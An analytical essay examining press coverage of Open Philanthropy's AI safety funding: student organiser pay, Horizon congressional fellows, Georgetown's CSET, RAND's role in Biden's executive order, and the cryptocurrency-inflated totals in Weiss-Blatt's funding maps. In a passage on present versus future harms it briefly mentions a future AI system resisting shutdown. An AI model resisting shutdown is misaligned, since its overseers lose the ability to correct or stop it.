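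The pair also expected pay to cause problems. Zabel wanted organising to be an attractive career, and argued that raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made a very strong group only five percentage points more likely. She worried that generous pay might look frivolous and would attract people who did not share the funder's goals. She thought outsiders would find high pay less strange at an AI safety group than at an effective altruism group, since people associate AI with high salaries.

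Tiku's account of that pay was the part of the article most likely to mislead. She reported that undergraduate leaders received "as much as $80,000 a year", and up to $100,000 a year for their groups' expenses. Gertler replied that the first figure was prorated, and that only someone taking a gap year to organise full time in an expensive city would get up to $80,000. Most organisers got much less. A later version of the terms, published by Open Philanthropy, gives a range of $45,000–80,000 for undergraduates working full time in the United States, reduced for part-time work. Mukobi's plan was based on an organiser working about ten hours a week, a quarter of full time, which would pay between $11,250 and $20,000 a year. That is still good money for a student job.

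Gertler made a similar point about expenses. He did not deny the $100,000 maximum, but said nearly all groups had much smaller budgets. He gave one American organiser's budget as typical: about $2,800 for food at events, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat, or about $7,500 in total. The later terms list common expenses as $2,000–40,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship*, a separate and more selective scheme, did automatically offer $100,000 a year for expenses to fellows supporting university groups, and Tiku or her source may have confused the two programmes. The later terms also list the health insurance payment for full-time fellows as $14,050, while Tiku reported $14,500.

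The whole programme was small compared with the sums elsewhere in the article. Open Philanthropy reported granting organisers $5,873,322 from 2022 to April 2024, which would average less than $59,000 per place over the whole period. It kept the programme going until July 2025, when it began handing over support for AI safety organisers to a smaller organisation, Kairos. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced the handover.

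### Nearly half a billion dollars

Later writers have most readily repeated the article's largest figure. Tiku wrote that Open Philanthropy alone had put "nearly half a billion dollars" into a "pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI". Gertler agreed with the amount but explained that it covered all of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI over eight years.

He said the figure works if some of the organisation's spending on effective altruism and on existential risk in general also counts as AI spending. That condition matters because the AI programme alone had probably not reached Tiku's figure in July 2023, when the article appeared. Almost two years later, in May 2025, Open Philanthropy valued the programme's grants at more than $450 million.

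Gertler wrote that less than 5% of the money had gone to "student-oriented activities like groups and courses". That is less than $25 million of the $500 million. Tiku had not claimed that students received it all, and her sentence went on to list think tanks, YouTube channels, prize competitions, research funding and scholarships. But that sentence called the entire sum a talent pipeline, and the one before it described donors recruiting "an army of elite college students". Georgetown's policy centre, which accounts for about a fifth of the total, belongs in such a pipeline only loosely.

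Gertler spoke for the funder and gave no breakdown, so his percentage needs checking as much as Tiku's total does. The public grants are consistent with his figure but don't prove it. The organiser fellowship's $5.9 million and the $2.4 million for Stanford's initiative add up to about $8.3 million, a third of the $25 million ceiling. Some of that money paid for groups and subjects unrelated to AI. The sum leaves out the Century Fellowship and the funding for online courses, because comparable totals aren't available for them. It is also unclear whether Gertler counted doctoral fellowships and scholarships as student-oriented. A reporter could reasonably count both as part of a talent pipeline, in which case the pipeline cost more than his 5% implies.

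The Post could have kept the figure and avoided the problem by reporting that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly $500 million on AI and related causes, of which no more than $25 million went to student groups and courses. Students would still have received more from one donor than most campus causes ever receive.

### Was the framing fair?

The headline describes schools as "fixated", but the article's evidence for this at Stanford is one student club, one course that covered AI alongside three other threats, a class on alignment that a postdoctoral fellow was due to teach in the computer science department, and Edwards's remark that faculty interest was growing. The other campuses appear only in a list of places with clubs. "How donors are recruiting students to AI safety" would have fitted what Tiku found. She may well not have written the headline, since, as Lizka noted, journalists generally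 don't. Another commenter, Linch, answered that this hardly matters to readers, who see the headline whoever wrote it.

Commenters on the Forum disagreed about the article. Nathan Young thought it "within tolerance" and its tone fairly supportive. Jeff Kaufman put it at about 40% of the way from unsupportive to supportive. He thought that Tiku had tried to present the facts accurately but had used loaded wording. She referred to "dorm-room musings" and called the students' fear "purely hypothetical", although the autonomous weapons that worried Edwards were hypothetical too. He also objected that she mentioned that Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law co-founded the AI company Anthropic while discussing a post Karnofsky wrote before that conflict of interest existed. Kaufman is right about the dates, but Karnofsky was still co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy in 2023, and readers of an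 article about its AI spending needed to know about his family's stake in the industry.

Kaufman's comment received more votes than Young's. Only five people commented, on a site run for the effective-altruism movement, so the thread is a poor guide to what most readers thought. One of the five posted a ChatGPT analysis of the article's tone, which quoted phrases, such as "legitimate field", that aren't in the article. None of the three Stanford interviewees took part.

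Tiku quoted both sides on whether AI safety distracts from present harms and endorsed neither. Gebru told her that "the conversation is just hijacked". Levine replied that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, but that both they and the more speculative dangers arise from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. He said others had neglected the speculative dangers, much as they had neglected pandemics before the coronavirus. Gertler added on the Forum that nobody treats worry about a large rise in sea level as a distraction from today's bad weather, and that some of the same safeguards might work against both kinds of AI harm.

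The shared cause is a good answer for a mortgage algorithm that is unintentionally racist, but it doesn't cover the harms Edwards had expected his students to worry about, such as surveillance, misinformation and weapons that select their own targets. Those systems may do exactly what their owners want, as may models trained on artists' work without payment, another complaint in the article. Better alignment with the designer's intentions would not help the people harmed. Gertler's comparison with climate change has a similar gap, since cutting emissions reduces both near and distant harm, while a technique that stops a future system from resisting shutdown may do nothing about facial recognition today. Gertler denied that concern about catastrophic harms distracts from present ones, but he relied on these arguments and gave no data on where attention had gone. Nor did anyone in the article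 offer evidence that attention to one kind of harm had reduced attention to the other.

### Two professors, one grant

Comparing Edwards and Luby gives a rough test of whether the money changed minds. They taught the same course, directed the same initiative and shared the same grants, but in July 2023 they disagreed about AI.

Edwards did not believe that AI could take over enough computers to end humanity. "Not happening," he told Tiku, because too many people were involved in running things and would be for another 20 or 30 years. He still considered climate change the bigger threat. He also criticized how the AI safety movement vetted its ideas. Writers posted drafts on online forums and revised them in response to comments, which he compared to a form of peer review that excluded the academic world. After ChatGPT and the rapid releases that followed, he accepted only that there should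 be room to think about the subject. In Tiku's account, Luby seemed to find the arguments about dangerous AI persuasive and had reordered his lessons on AI so that students would see the risks as imminent. He said that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned.

Edwards took the money and then told a national newspaper that the donor's main fear was unfounded, which suggests that the grants had not bought his agreement. Two people are too few to show what funding usually does, however, and a donor can influence a university without changing anyone's mind. The grants paid for student fellowships, speakers and career advice, which a sceptical director can run for students who are less sceptical than he is. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* reported that the directors were interested in supporting new courses on synthetic biology and on AI that does not share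 human aims. With more money they could offer more teaching on AI, whatever Edwards thought of the danger.

Luby's change of emphasis is also hard to trace to the grants. In the same months, two founders of modern machine learning gave public warnings about AI: Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about its dangers, and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause. Those warnings were reason enough for a professor to change his lessons. The course had included AI as one of its four threats since Edwards and Luby began developing it in 2018, the year before Open Philanthropy first funded their teaching.

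## What did Politico trace, and how much of it concerned universities?

After The Washington Post traced Open Philanthropy's money to students, Politico traced it to governments. Between September 2023 and March 2024, it described how people with ties to effective altruism came to advise ministers in London and legislators in Washington. Politico's argument had little to do with universities, but most of the money went to them, because Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had received far more than the other organisations Politico named.

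### The series

Laurie Clarke wrote the first article, about Britain. Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying, wrote the rest from Washington.

| Date | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Sep 2023 | *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* | Advisers around the British prime minister |
| 13 Oct 2023 | *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* | Fellows in government, think tanks, Georgetown |
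| 3 Dec 2023 | *Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants ...* | Company money for congressional staff |
| 16 Dec 2023 | *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* | The RAND Corporation |
| 26 Dec 2023 | *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* | RAND and a federal agency |
| 30 Dec 2023 | *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington* | Effective altruists and the capital's established policy circles |
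| 23 Feb 2024 | *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* | Lobbying by AI safety groups |
| 25 Mar 2024 | *A $665M crypto war chest roils AI safety fight* | The Future of Life Institute |

Clarke's article came out seven weeks before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, and she was interested in who had influence with the prime minister. The last article in the table depends on how one values a gift of cryptocurrency. Only in the October article was a university among the main recipients of the funding, and other journalists and politicians took up that article the most.

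Semafor reported on many of the same subjects a week later. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) described several young organisations, none of them part of a university, that wanted limits on advanced AI models or tighter controls on chip exports to China.

### Fifteen fellows

Bordelon reported in October that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, who were specialists placed temporarily in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that began in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

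Several fellows worked for senators involved in AI legislation. Majority leader Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's work on AI with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of those three colleagues had a fellow working on AI or a related issue, as Lazzaro (2023) noted in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter about Bordelon's findings. Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a plan to license AI developers, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

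Open Philanthropy's grant record supports the figure. It lists $2,869,940 for the 2022 group and names 15 fellows and their hosts. Two fellows worked in Congress, three in federal agencies and ten at think tanks and research centres. The total averages about $191,000 per fellow, but this is not a salary, because the money also covers training, running costs and grants to some of the hosts.

Two of the ten research placements were at Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security and one was at CSET, so universities hosted three of the 15 fellows. "AI fellows" is too narrow a description of the first group, because the scheme also covered biosecurity and several hosts, including the health department's emergency-response office, had little need for an AI specialist.

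Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship in 2021, invited questions about it on a public forum and published the fellows' names, so Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert is hard to accept. A senator's constituents would still have had no particular reason to look there, and a fellow's business card need not mention who pays. The complaint about disclosure is fair if it concerns what Congress tells the public.

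"Took over" in the headline also overstates the influence of fifteen people, most of them outside government. Even the larger group of 2023 was small compared with the companies' own lobbying. Lazzaro put federal lobbying spending by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at nearly $69 million in 2022, about 24 times the cost of that year's fellows. Fellows, however, work inside the offices where lobbyists have to ask for meetings.

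### Was Horizon separate from its funder?

Mike Levine, the Open Philanthropy spokesman who had also answered the Post, told Politico that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders "originally started the fellowship as consultants to Open Phil" until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. The New American, a right-wing magazine hostile to the enterprise, included that reply in its account of the story, along with his denial that Open Philanthropy had any say in screening, training or placing fellows.

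For the first group, that denial is hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's own documents. *Technology Policy Fellowship* describes a programme under the funder's name that would choose applicants, train them and help match them with a host. The aim stated in the 2021 announcement was to enlarge the community of people working where American policy met Open Philanthropy's longtermist work. The application form asked candidates to explain how their interests and plans aligned with the funder's goals.

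Bordelon cited a Google document from August 2022 on whom the fellowship would consider. The 2021 form is also relevant because it asked about goals. That question favours people who already share the funder's outlook, or who can write as if they do, though it is not a loyalty test and most scholarship committees ask something similar.

Levine's account is more plausible for the later groups, which Horizon ran itself, but Horizon still depended on the same donors. The Washington Examiner reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, four times the initial sum. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave millions more. Some of that money may also have come from Moskovitz and Tuna, since the foundation makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

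Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves each fellow's work to the host. By the time of the Examiner's article, published after August 2025, it had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. It had also sent fellows to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Some fellows had published essays opposing the apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation of AI.

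The fellows' essays are better evidence than the party balance that Horizon wasn't choosing people for their beliefs. A funder who wanted Congress to take AI risk seriously would want fellows in both parties, so an even split is compatible with choosing for belief. It is harder to explain why Horizon would then choose fellows who argue in public against the funder's main concern.

However, the Examiner found two Horizon profiles of fellows that mentioned work on export controls, a policy many effective altruists support. Both fellows later received government job offers. The Examiner also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill giving American customers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on it. Banks had other reasons to want such a bill, since many national security conservatives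 favour keeping chips from China.

### Georgetown

Bordelon reported that Georgetown's CSET received $55 million and then another $42 million, and that RAND received $15.5 million. With the fellowship money, the total is about $115 million, 84% of which went to Georgetown. The article mentions Stanford only in passing. Politico therefore reported a larger sum going to a university than any in the Post's article about campuses, but Bordelon treated CSET as one of several Washington think tanks.

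That was sensible for Bordelon's purposes, because CSET was founded to advise the government and he was writing about its standing in Washington. Counting CSET as academic research raises the universities' share of Open Philanthropy's AI grants from about 6% to about 28%. Georgetown's share was larger still when Bordelon was writing. In October 2023, Matsakis put Open Philanthropy's AI spending at more than $330 million, and the $101.9 million recorded for CSET is close to a third of that.

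The Washington Examiner later wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded CSET "almost entirely", and other donors' records support this. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page lists $2 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity in November 2019, and the foundation gave another $3 million for the same programme in March 2022. Together, these grants are roughly a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy gave. The Public Interest Technology University Network also contributed, but too little to change this conclusion.

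CSET's leaders said the centre chose its own work even though it had one dominant donor. When the 2021 money arrived, director Dewey Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the centre now had more freedom to find the problems that mattered most to agencies and Congress, while Tessa Baker, its director of operations, said the donor could trust CSET to pursue "the mission that's stated in the letters of the grant agreement".

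Open Philanthropy gave CSET the $38.9 million as general support, which left the choice of projects to the centre, but said it had CSET's work on security and AI particularly in mind. Within that subject, CSET produced reports on military AI, robotics patents and small data. These are ordinary topics for a security think tank and have little to do with human extinction, so the reports were of little use to the donor if it wanted CSET to promote concern about the most extreme risks.

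Open Philanthropy's influence is easier to see in the choice of people. When it explained the 2019 grant, it praised founding director Jason Matheny partly for broadly sharing its interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible. Helen Toner, the first director of strategy, had been an Open Philanthropy research analyst. Other members of the founding team came from the CIA, the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and a consultancy, so the funder was hardly filling the center with effective altruists. But it had picked a leader whose views it liked, and it did not need to instruct him afterwards.

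One stated goal of the grant was to prepare staff, students, faculty and affiliates for key roles in policy. By the 2021 grant, more than 70 Georgetown students had worked on CSET's reports as research assistants. This was recruitment through a university, with a far larger budget than any student club had, and Politico could have given it more attention.

Some of CSET's people went into government. Matheny took senior posts in Joe Biden's White House in March 2021. He brought in Benjamin Buchanan, who ran CSET's cybersecurity programme, to help with AI policy, according to documents the Examiner obtained under freedom-of-information law. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allowed this arrangement, and it also lets nonprofits pay for fellows in federal offices.

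Because of the reimbursement, taxpayers rather than the donor ended up paying for Buchanan's time in the White House, so his case differs from a Horizon fellow's. He told the Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule, had answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and was one of many experts whom both Biden and Donald Trump had hired this way. The Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that his ties to CSET did not mean its donors dictated his opinions.

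### The donors' ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Bordelon's most serious charge was that Open Philanthropy had an interest in the companies that new rules would govern. The ties were real.

Open Philanthropy had promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he served until 2021. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy received no shares in return. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had led an investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016.

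The links to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz was a major investor in its first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. As the Post had mentioned, Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law were among its founders. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. He had also been the grant investigator for CSET's launch grant and for the $38.9 million that followed.

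Grantees also had ties to AI companies. Matheny, who ran RAND by 2023, was one of five trustees of the body that oversees Anthropic, according to a letter to him from Senator Ted Cruz (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz noted that Matheny also sat on Horizon's board, and that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, had been a director of OpenAI. Toner had also joined OpenAI's board. Some retellings exaggerated the facts, and Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, which it has never been.

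Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told reporters that fellows should not work on policies in which the organisation paying them has an interest, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest. His objection applies even if no one behaved badly. Conflict-of-interest rules exist because outsiders usually can't tell whether an interest affected a decision. Even one effective altruist who defended Horizon's fellows in an online discussion of the article thought it reasonable to raise the investments, board seats and marriages.

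The dates weaken the suggestion that the money was meant to help the companies. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016 and launched CSET in January 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so it cannot have founded the centre to help that firm. The 2021 grants came when Moskovitz was already investing or about to, so they fall within the period of conflict, but they continued a programme that Open Philanthropy had chosen earlier, for reasons it had published.

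Moskovitz's most concrete answer was to move his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This dealt with the crudest version of the accusation, since he could no longer profit personally. However, the charity also pays for AI policy work and will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, so the charity now has the conflict.

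### Would licensing have helped the incumbents?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that Open Philanthropy's network was promoting a licensing system whose requirements only a few companies could meet. She argued that this would entrench existing monopolies. The companies best placed to meet the requirements were the ones with ties to Open Philanthropy, so licensing would benefit them.

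Levine replied that rules aimed only at the most powerful models would create costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources, like OpenAI and Anthropic". He said start-ups and independent researchers would have an advantage because they were building less dangerous systems and would need no licence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, disagreed, saying any limit on who may build "risky" AI would favour today's leading firms.

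Levine and Raji were talking about different competitors. As Levine said, a rule that applies only above a certain level of computing power or ability spares a small company making a legal-research tool. Raji's worry applies to companies trying to catch up with OpenAI, because they have to pay for compliance before they have the revenue to cover it. How much the rule protects incumbents depends on where the threshold sits and what the licence requires. If the threshold stays fixed while ordinary models improve, smaller developers will eventually cross it and lose the exemption Levine described.

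Neither side estimated compliance costs. Anthropic and OpenAI also didn't always want the same thing. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep Biden's export controls on advanced chips, while OpenAI's Altman argued that access to such chips wasn't what was holding American firms back. A network serving both companies would have had trouble choosing a position on export controls, the issue its fellows and former staff were most often accused of influencing.

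Only part of the charge holds up. Open Philanthropy's funders and staff stood to gain, financially or through their families, if firms affected by the policies its grantees discussed succeeded, and readers were entitled to know that. Bordelon did not show that this interest had shaped a grant or that a fellow had written a clause to benefit a company.

### From "funded by" to "speaks for"

The best evidence that a grantee influenced policy concerns RAND. Bordelon reported in December that its staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and had worked particularly on the section requiring developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reported that RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, described the organisation's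 job as researching the important questions of the day and sharing the results. RAND also said it had provided only initial recommendations for some of the provisions.

Those accounts differ in degree. Matheny told his staff before the order came out that RAND's analysis had informed it, so RAND must have played some part. Cruz's letter adds that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, almost six weeks before Biden signed it. If so, much of what RAND wanted was already public. The overlap does not show whether the ideas began at RAND or were already common among the people consulted.

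RAND influenced the order, and by Cruz's count Open Philanthropy had given RAND about $16 million for AI work that year. Those facts alone don't show that Open Philanthropy wrote the order. RAND also does research under contract for the Department of Homeland Security, and the same reasoning would imply that RAND speaks for that department too. To show that the donor's money determined the advice, a reporter would need evidence such as drafts that changed after a funder's comments or a grant agreement that specified the conclusions.

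Other fellowships raise the same difficulty. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973. Bordelon's 3 December article was about AI staff whom Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were funding through the association. In December 2022 Politico had reported that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration.

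If Open Philanthropy's fellows speak for Open Philanthropy, the same reasoning implies that the companies' fellows speak for Google and Microsoft, which have a far more direct financial interest in AI rules. The association and Horizon both give the same assurance that their fellows serve their hosts, so accepting it from the association is a reason to consider it from Horizon. All of these programs, including Horizon's, may still tilt advice towards their funders. The comparison suggests that the problem is mostly that outsiders can pay government staff, which Congress has allowed for half a century, partly because it pays too little to hire specialists itself.

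The fellows' placements may also reflect what senators already wanted. Heinrich, who hosted one of the first 15, had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before the fellowship. An office that works on AI is likely to ask for an AI fellow, so one would expect to find fellows in the offices that lead on AI with or without any influence. Nobody published the useful comparison, between offices that hosted fellows and similar offices that asked for one and didn't get one.

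Two of the groups Matsakis described shared Open Philanthropy's worries but not, as far as their founders said, its money. Eric Gastfriend told her that he was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and Daniel Colson said that anonymous donors from technology and finance had started the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute. Both men had earlier organised student groups for effective altruism, Gastfriend at Harvard. Their politics came from the movement and would presumably have been the same without a grant, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that donors bought every grantee's opinions.

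Universities are the clearest counterexamples to the idea that institutions funded by Moskovitz speak for him. Raji criticised Open Philanthropy from Berkeley, whose Center for Human-Compatible AI it had given $17.7 million, and Paul Edwards dismissed Open Philanthropy's main fear while running a Stanford programme on its money. The case that CSET speaks for Moskovitz is stronger, because Open Philanthropy created the centre and paid nearly all its bills, but it would have to rest on what CSET published.

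### The critics Politico relied on

Much of the October article's argument that Open Philanthropy was steering Washington the wrong way came from Raji and Venkatasubramanian, including the claims that attention to long-term risk was crowding out attention to present harms and that licensing would entrench the leading firms. The article's grant figures and placements do not depend on either source.

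Both were well qualified. Raji studies how to audit AI systems and had worked on racial and gender bias in facial recognition. Venkatasubramanian had helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers discrimination, privacy and other harms from automated systems. They also had a stake in the dispute, because they had spent years on the problems they thought Congress might neglect, and any shift of attention towards catastrophic risk would reduce the audience for their work.

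Venkatasubramanian told Bordelon that there was a push to make long-term risk the only concern, on the grounds that AI would take over the world, "Terminator, blah blah blah". He also raised good questions about the basis for such claims, how likely they were to come true and how certain anyone could be. Effective altruists complained that they had written about all of these questions at great length and that the article included none of it. Some of them admitted that they had written mostly for each other, in jargon, and that estimates of when dangerous AI might arrive varied enormously.

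Bordelon could have tested the crowding-out claim by counting hearings, bills or witnesses on each subject before and after the fellows arrived. The two critics' opinion is evidence that informed people in the field were worried, but it can't replace that count. The article also notes that Senator Blumenthal had both an Open Philanthropy fellow and a licensing plan, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation that the network was keeping Congress from regulating technology companies.

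## How were the independent funding maps made, and can their totals be trusted?

Reporters at the Post and Politico traced money to particular campuses and offices, while Nirit Weiss-Blatt tried to add all of it up. In December 2023 she claimed in the title of an article in her newsletter, AI Panic, that effective altruism had funded the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem with half a billion dollars. She then published a guide to the organisations in that ecosystem, and within a year she had raised the total to $1.6 billion. Her first total is plausible if it is taken to mean what a few funders gave under the heading of AI risk. The $1.6 billion is much too high as a measure of spending on AI, chiefly because it includes a gift of cryptocurrency at its full value on the day it arrived.

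### How Weiss-Blatt reached half a billion dollars

Weiss-Blatt began with grant pages on the funders' websites and with two compilations. OpenBook is a searchable collection of grants from several effective altruist funders, and Vipul Naik's Donations List records gifts by donor and recipient. All of these sources are public, so her work is easier to repeat than a story that depends on confidential sources. But the compilers took most of their entries from the funders' announcements, so a grant listed both on a funder's website and in a compilation usually has not been confirmed independently.

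She then chose which grants to count and added up the amounts. In her Techdirt review of 2023, most of the money comes from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. She wrote that the total covered grants for reducing risks from advanced AI and left out work on "near-term" problems, including jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. Her description nearly matches the name of Open Philanthropy's programme, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so she seems to have sorted grants largely by the funder's label.

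Sorting by label is quick and consistent, but the label covers some work on problems she said she had left out. Under that label, Open Philanthropy's records list a $223,000 grant to Lee Foster to build a database of attempts to misuse large language models. The Yale study of how persuasive those models are and the Minnesota test of automated legal work also concern systems people already use. The three grants total about $893,000, less than 0.2% of half a billion dollars, so they hardly affect the sum.

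OpenAI is a bigger problem for the totals. The $30 million that Open Philanthropy promised the company in 2017 was for AI safety, and the *Timeline of AI safety* lists it beside a $3.75 million grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A total of what the funder gave in the name of AI risk should include both. But about 6% of the half billion dollars may then have gone to the company that made ChatGPT, which would surprise a reader who took the total as the budget of a campaign against AI.

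### Which universities are in the total?

Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt reviews name no university recipients and give no subtotal for universities, but her method would pick up the university grants in Open Philanthropy's database. Georgetown received by far the most, $101.9 million. Berkeley was next with $18.8 million paid directly to the university, nearly all of it for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Stanford received about $3.2 million for its existential risk initiative, Percy Liang's research and the smaller alignment project. Carnegie Mellon and Cornell each received less than $1 million before the 2024 benchmark grants.

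Georgetown, Berkeley and Stanford together received about $124 million, a quarter of the half billion. Without Georgetown, the total is about $22 million. Neither figure includes money that reached Berkeley's centre through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

Whether Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) belongs on a map of existential-risk work depends on whether the map-maker classifies grants by the donor's purpose or the recipient's work. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* names CSET as an example of a grantee that gives governments better advice on matters likely to affect how "transformative AI" turns out, such as technological competition between great powers. It describes the AI governance grants it lists as motivated "at least in part" by their hoped-for effect in that area. CSET therefore qualifies by the donor's purpose,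 but most of its own work, on subjects such as military AI and robotics patents, does not. Weiss-Blatt's phrase "funded the ecosystem" fits either reading, and about a fifth of her first total depends on which one the reader takes.

Berkeley's centre is easier to classify. Its founders set it up to study how to build machines that pursue what people want, and its donor paid for that research. Some of the work would interest people who don't fear extinction from AI, but a map without the centre would omit one of the best-known academic groups in AI safety.

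### How the total grew

Weiss-Blatt revised the total several times. She explained one of the increases in a post on X, which is saved in a collection of links called *Test Information Space*. She wrote that two summaries of public data, totaling $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, and that the totals were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion with that money included.

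| Where the total appeared | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Panic and Techdirt, December 2023 | $500 million | Grants from Open Philanthropy and three smaller funds |
| Post on X | $883 million | A larger summary of public grants |
| Post on X | $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion | Each summary plus the Future of Life Institute's $665 million |
| Techdirt, December 2024 | $1.6 billion | A higher figure for Open Philanthropy, plus the institute's money |
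| Fortune, November 2025 | More than $1 billion | Giving by Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried |

The sums are correct, apart from some rounding down ($500 million plus $665 million is closer to $1.2 billion). The unexplained $383 million difference between the two summaries of public data matters more.

A footnote to Techdirt's *2024*, her review of that year, offers a likely answer. In it she raised the Open Philanthropy figure from $735 million to about $780 million and explained that it combined three grant categories: AI risk, "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". If the $735 million was part of the $883 million, the other funders accounted for $148 million. Subtracting that from the first total leaves about $350 million for Open Philanthropy, close to the $330 million or more that Semafor reported for its entire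 AI programme in October 2023. The first summary therefore probably used only the AI category, while the larger one added both categories for global catastrophic risks. Her final figure is consistent with this, since $780 million, $148 million and $665 million add up to $1.593 billion.

Adding those two categories raises the total by more than all the smaller funders combined. Weiss-Blatt described the three as different names for funding the same AI safety groups, and this is partly true. The University of Texas grant for AI safety research, for example, was filed under global catastrophic risks. But an Open Philanthropy staff member wrote that the team making these grants works on catastrophic risks from both AI and biohazards. The $1.5 million for Stanford's initiative, which covered much more than AI, was filed under the same category. Weiss-Blatt also counts $7.5 million for Kurzgesagt,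 a YouTube channel that makes animated videos on many areas of science, as part of the money behind AI doom. About $330 million of the $780 million lies outside the AI programme, and only a grant-by-grant reading could show how much of that is for AI.

A narrower total can also mislead. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making and is sceptical of claims about superintelligence, wrote that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to safety research "focused on alignment". That is close to Semafor's figure for the whole AI programme. If it is the same total, nearly a third went to Georgetown, which does policy analysis, not alignment research.

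### What was the Shiba Inu donation worth?

The largest single addition to the map was Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute of a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* calls the gift "large and unconditional" and says that it partly serves as an endowment. The money can be traced after it arrived through the institute's tax filings, which ProPublica republishes.

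| Year | Contributions received | Gain or loss on asset sales | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | none | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | −$123.6 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | −$90.0 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | −$0.3 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
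| 2024 | $21.1 million | none | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |

American charities record donated property at its market value when they receive it, so the $670.5 million for 2021 includes the tokens at their price on arrival. The losses in the story's next two columns, which total $213.6 million, came when the institute sold. If all of that relates to the tokens, the sales brought in about $450 million. Net assets fell by a further $61 million in 2022 that the year's income and expenses don't explain, which would usually mean that assets the institute still held had lost value. A reasonable estimate of the gift's value in usable money is $390 million to $450 million.

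Weiss-Blatt wrote that the Future of Life Institute "managed to convert" the tokens to $665 million with the help of FTX and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. She was right that the small charity had become very rich, but the filings don't support $665 million as the proceeds. The institute's *Statements of Financial Position* show $28,400 in digital assets at the end of 2022.

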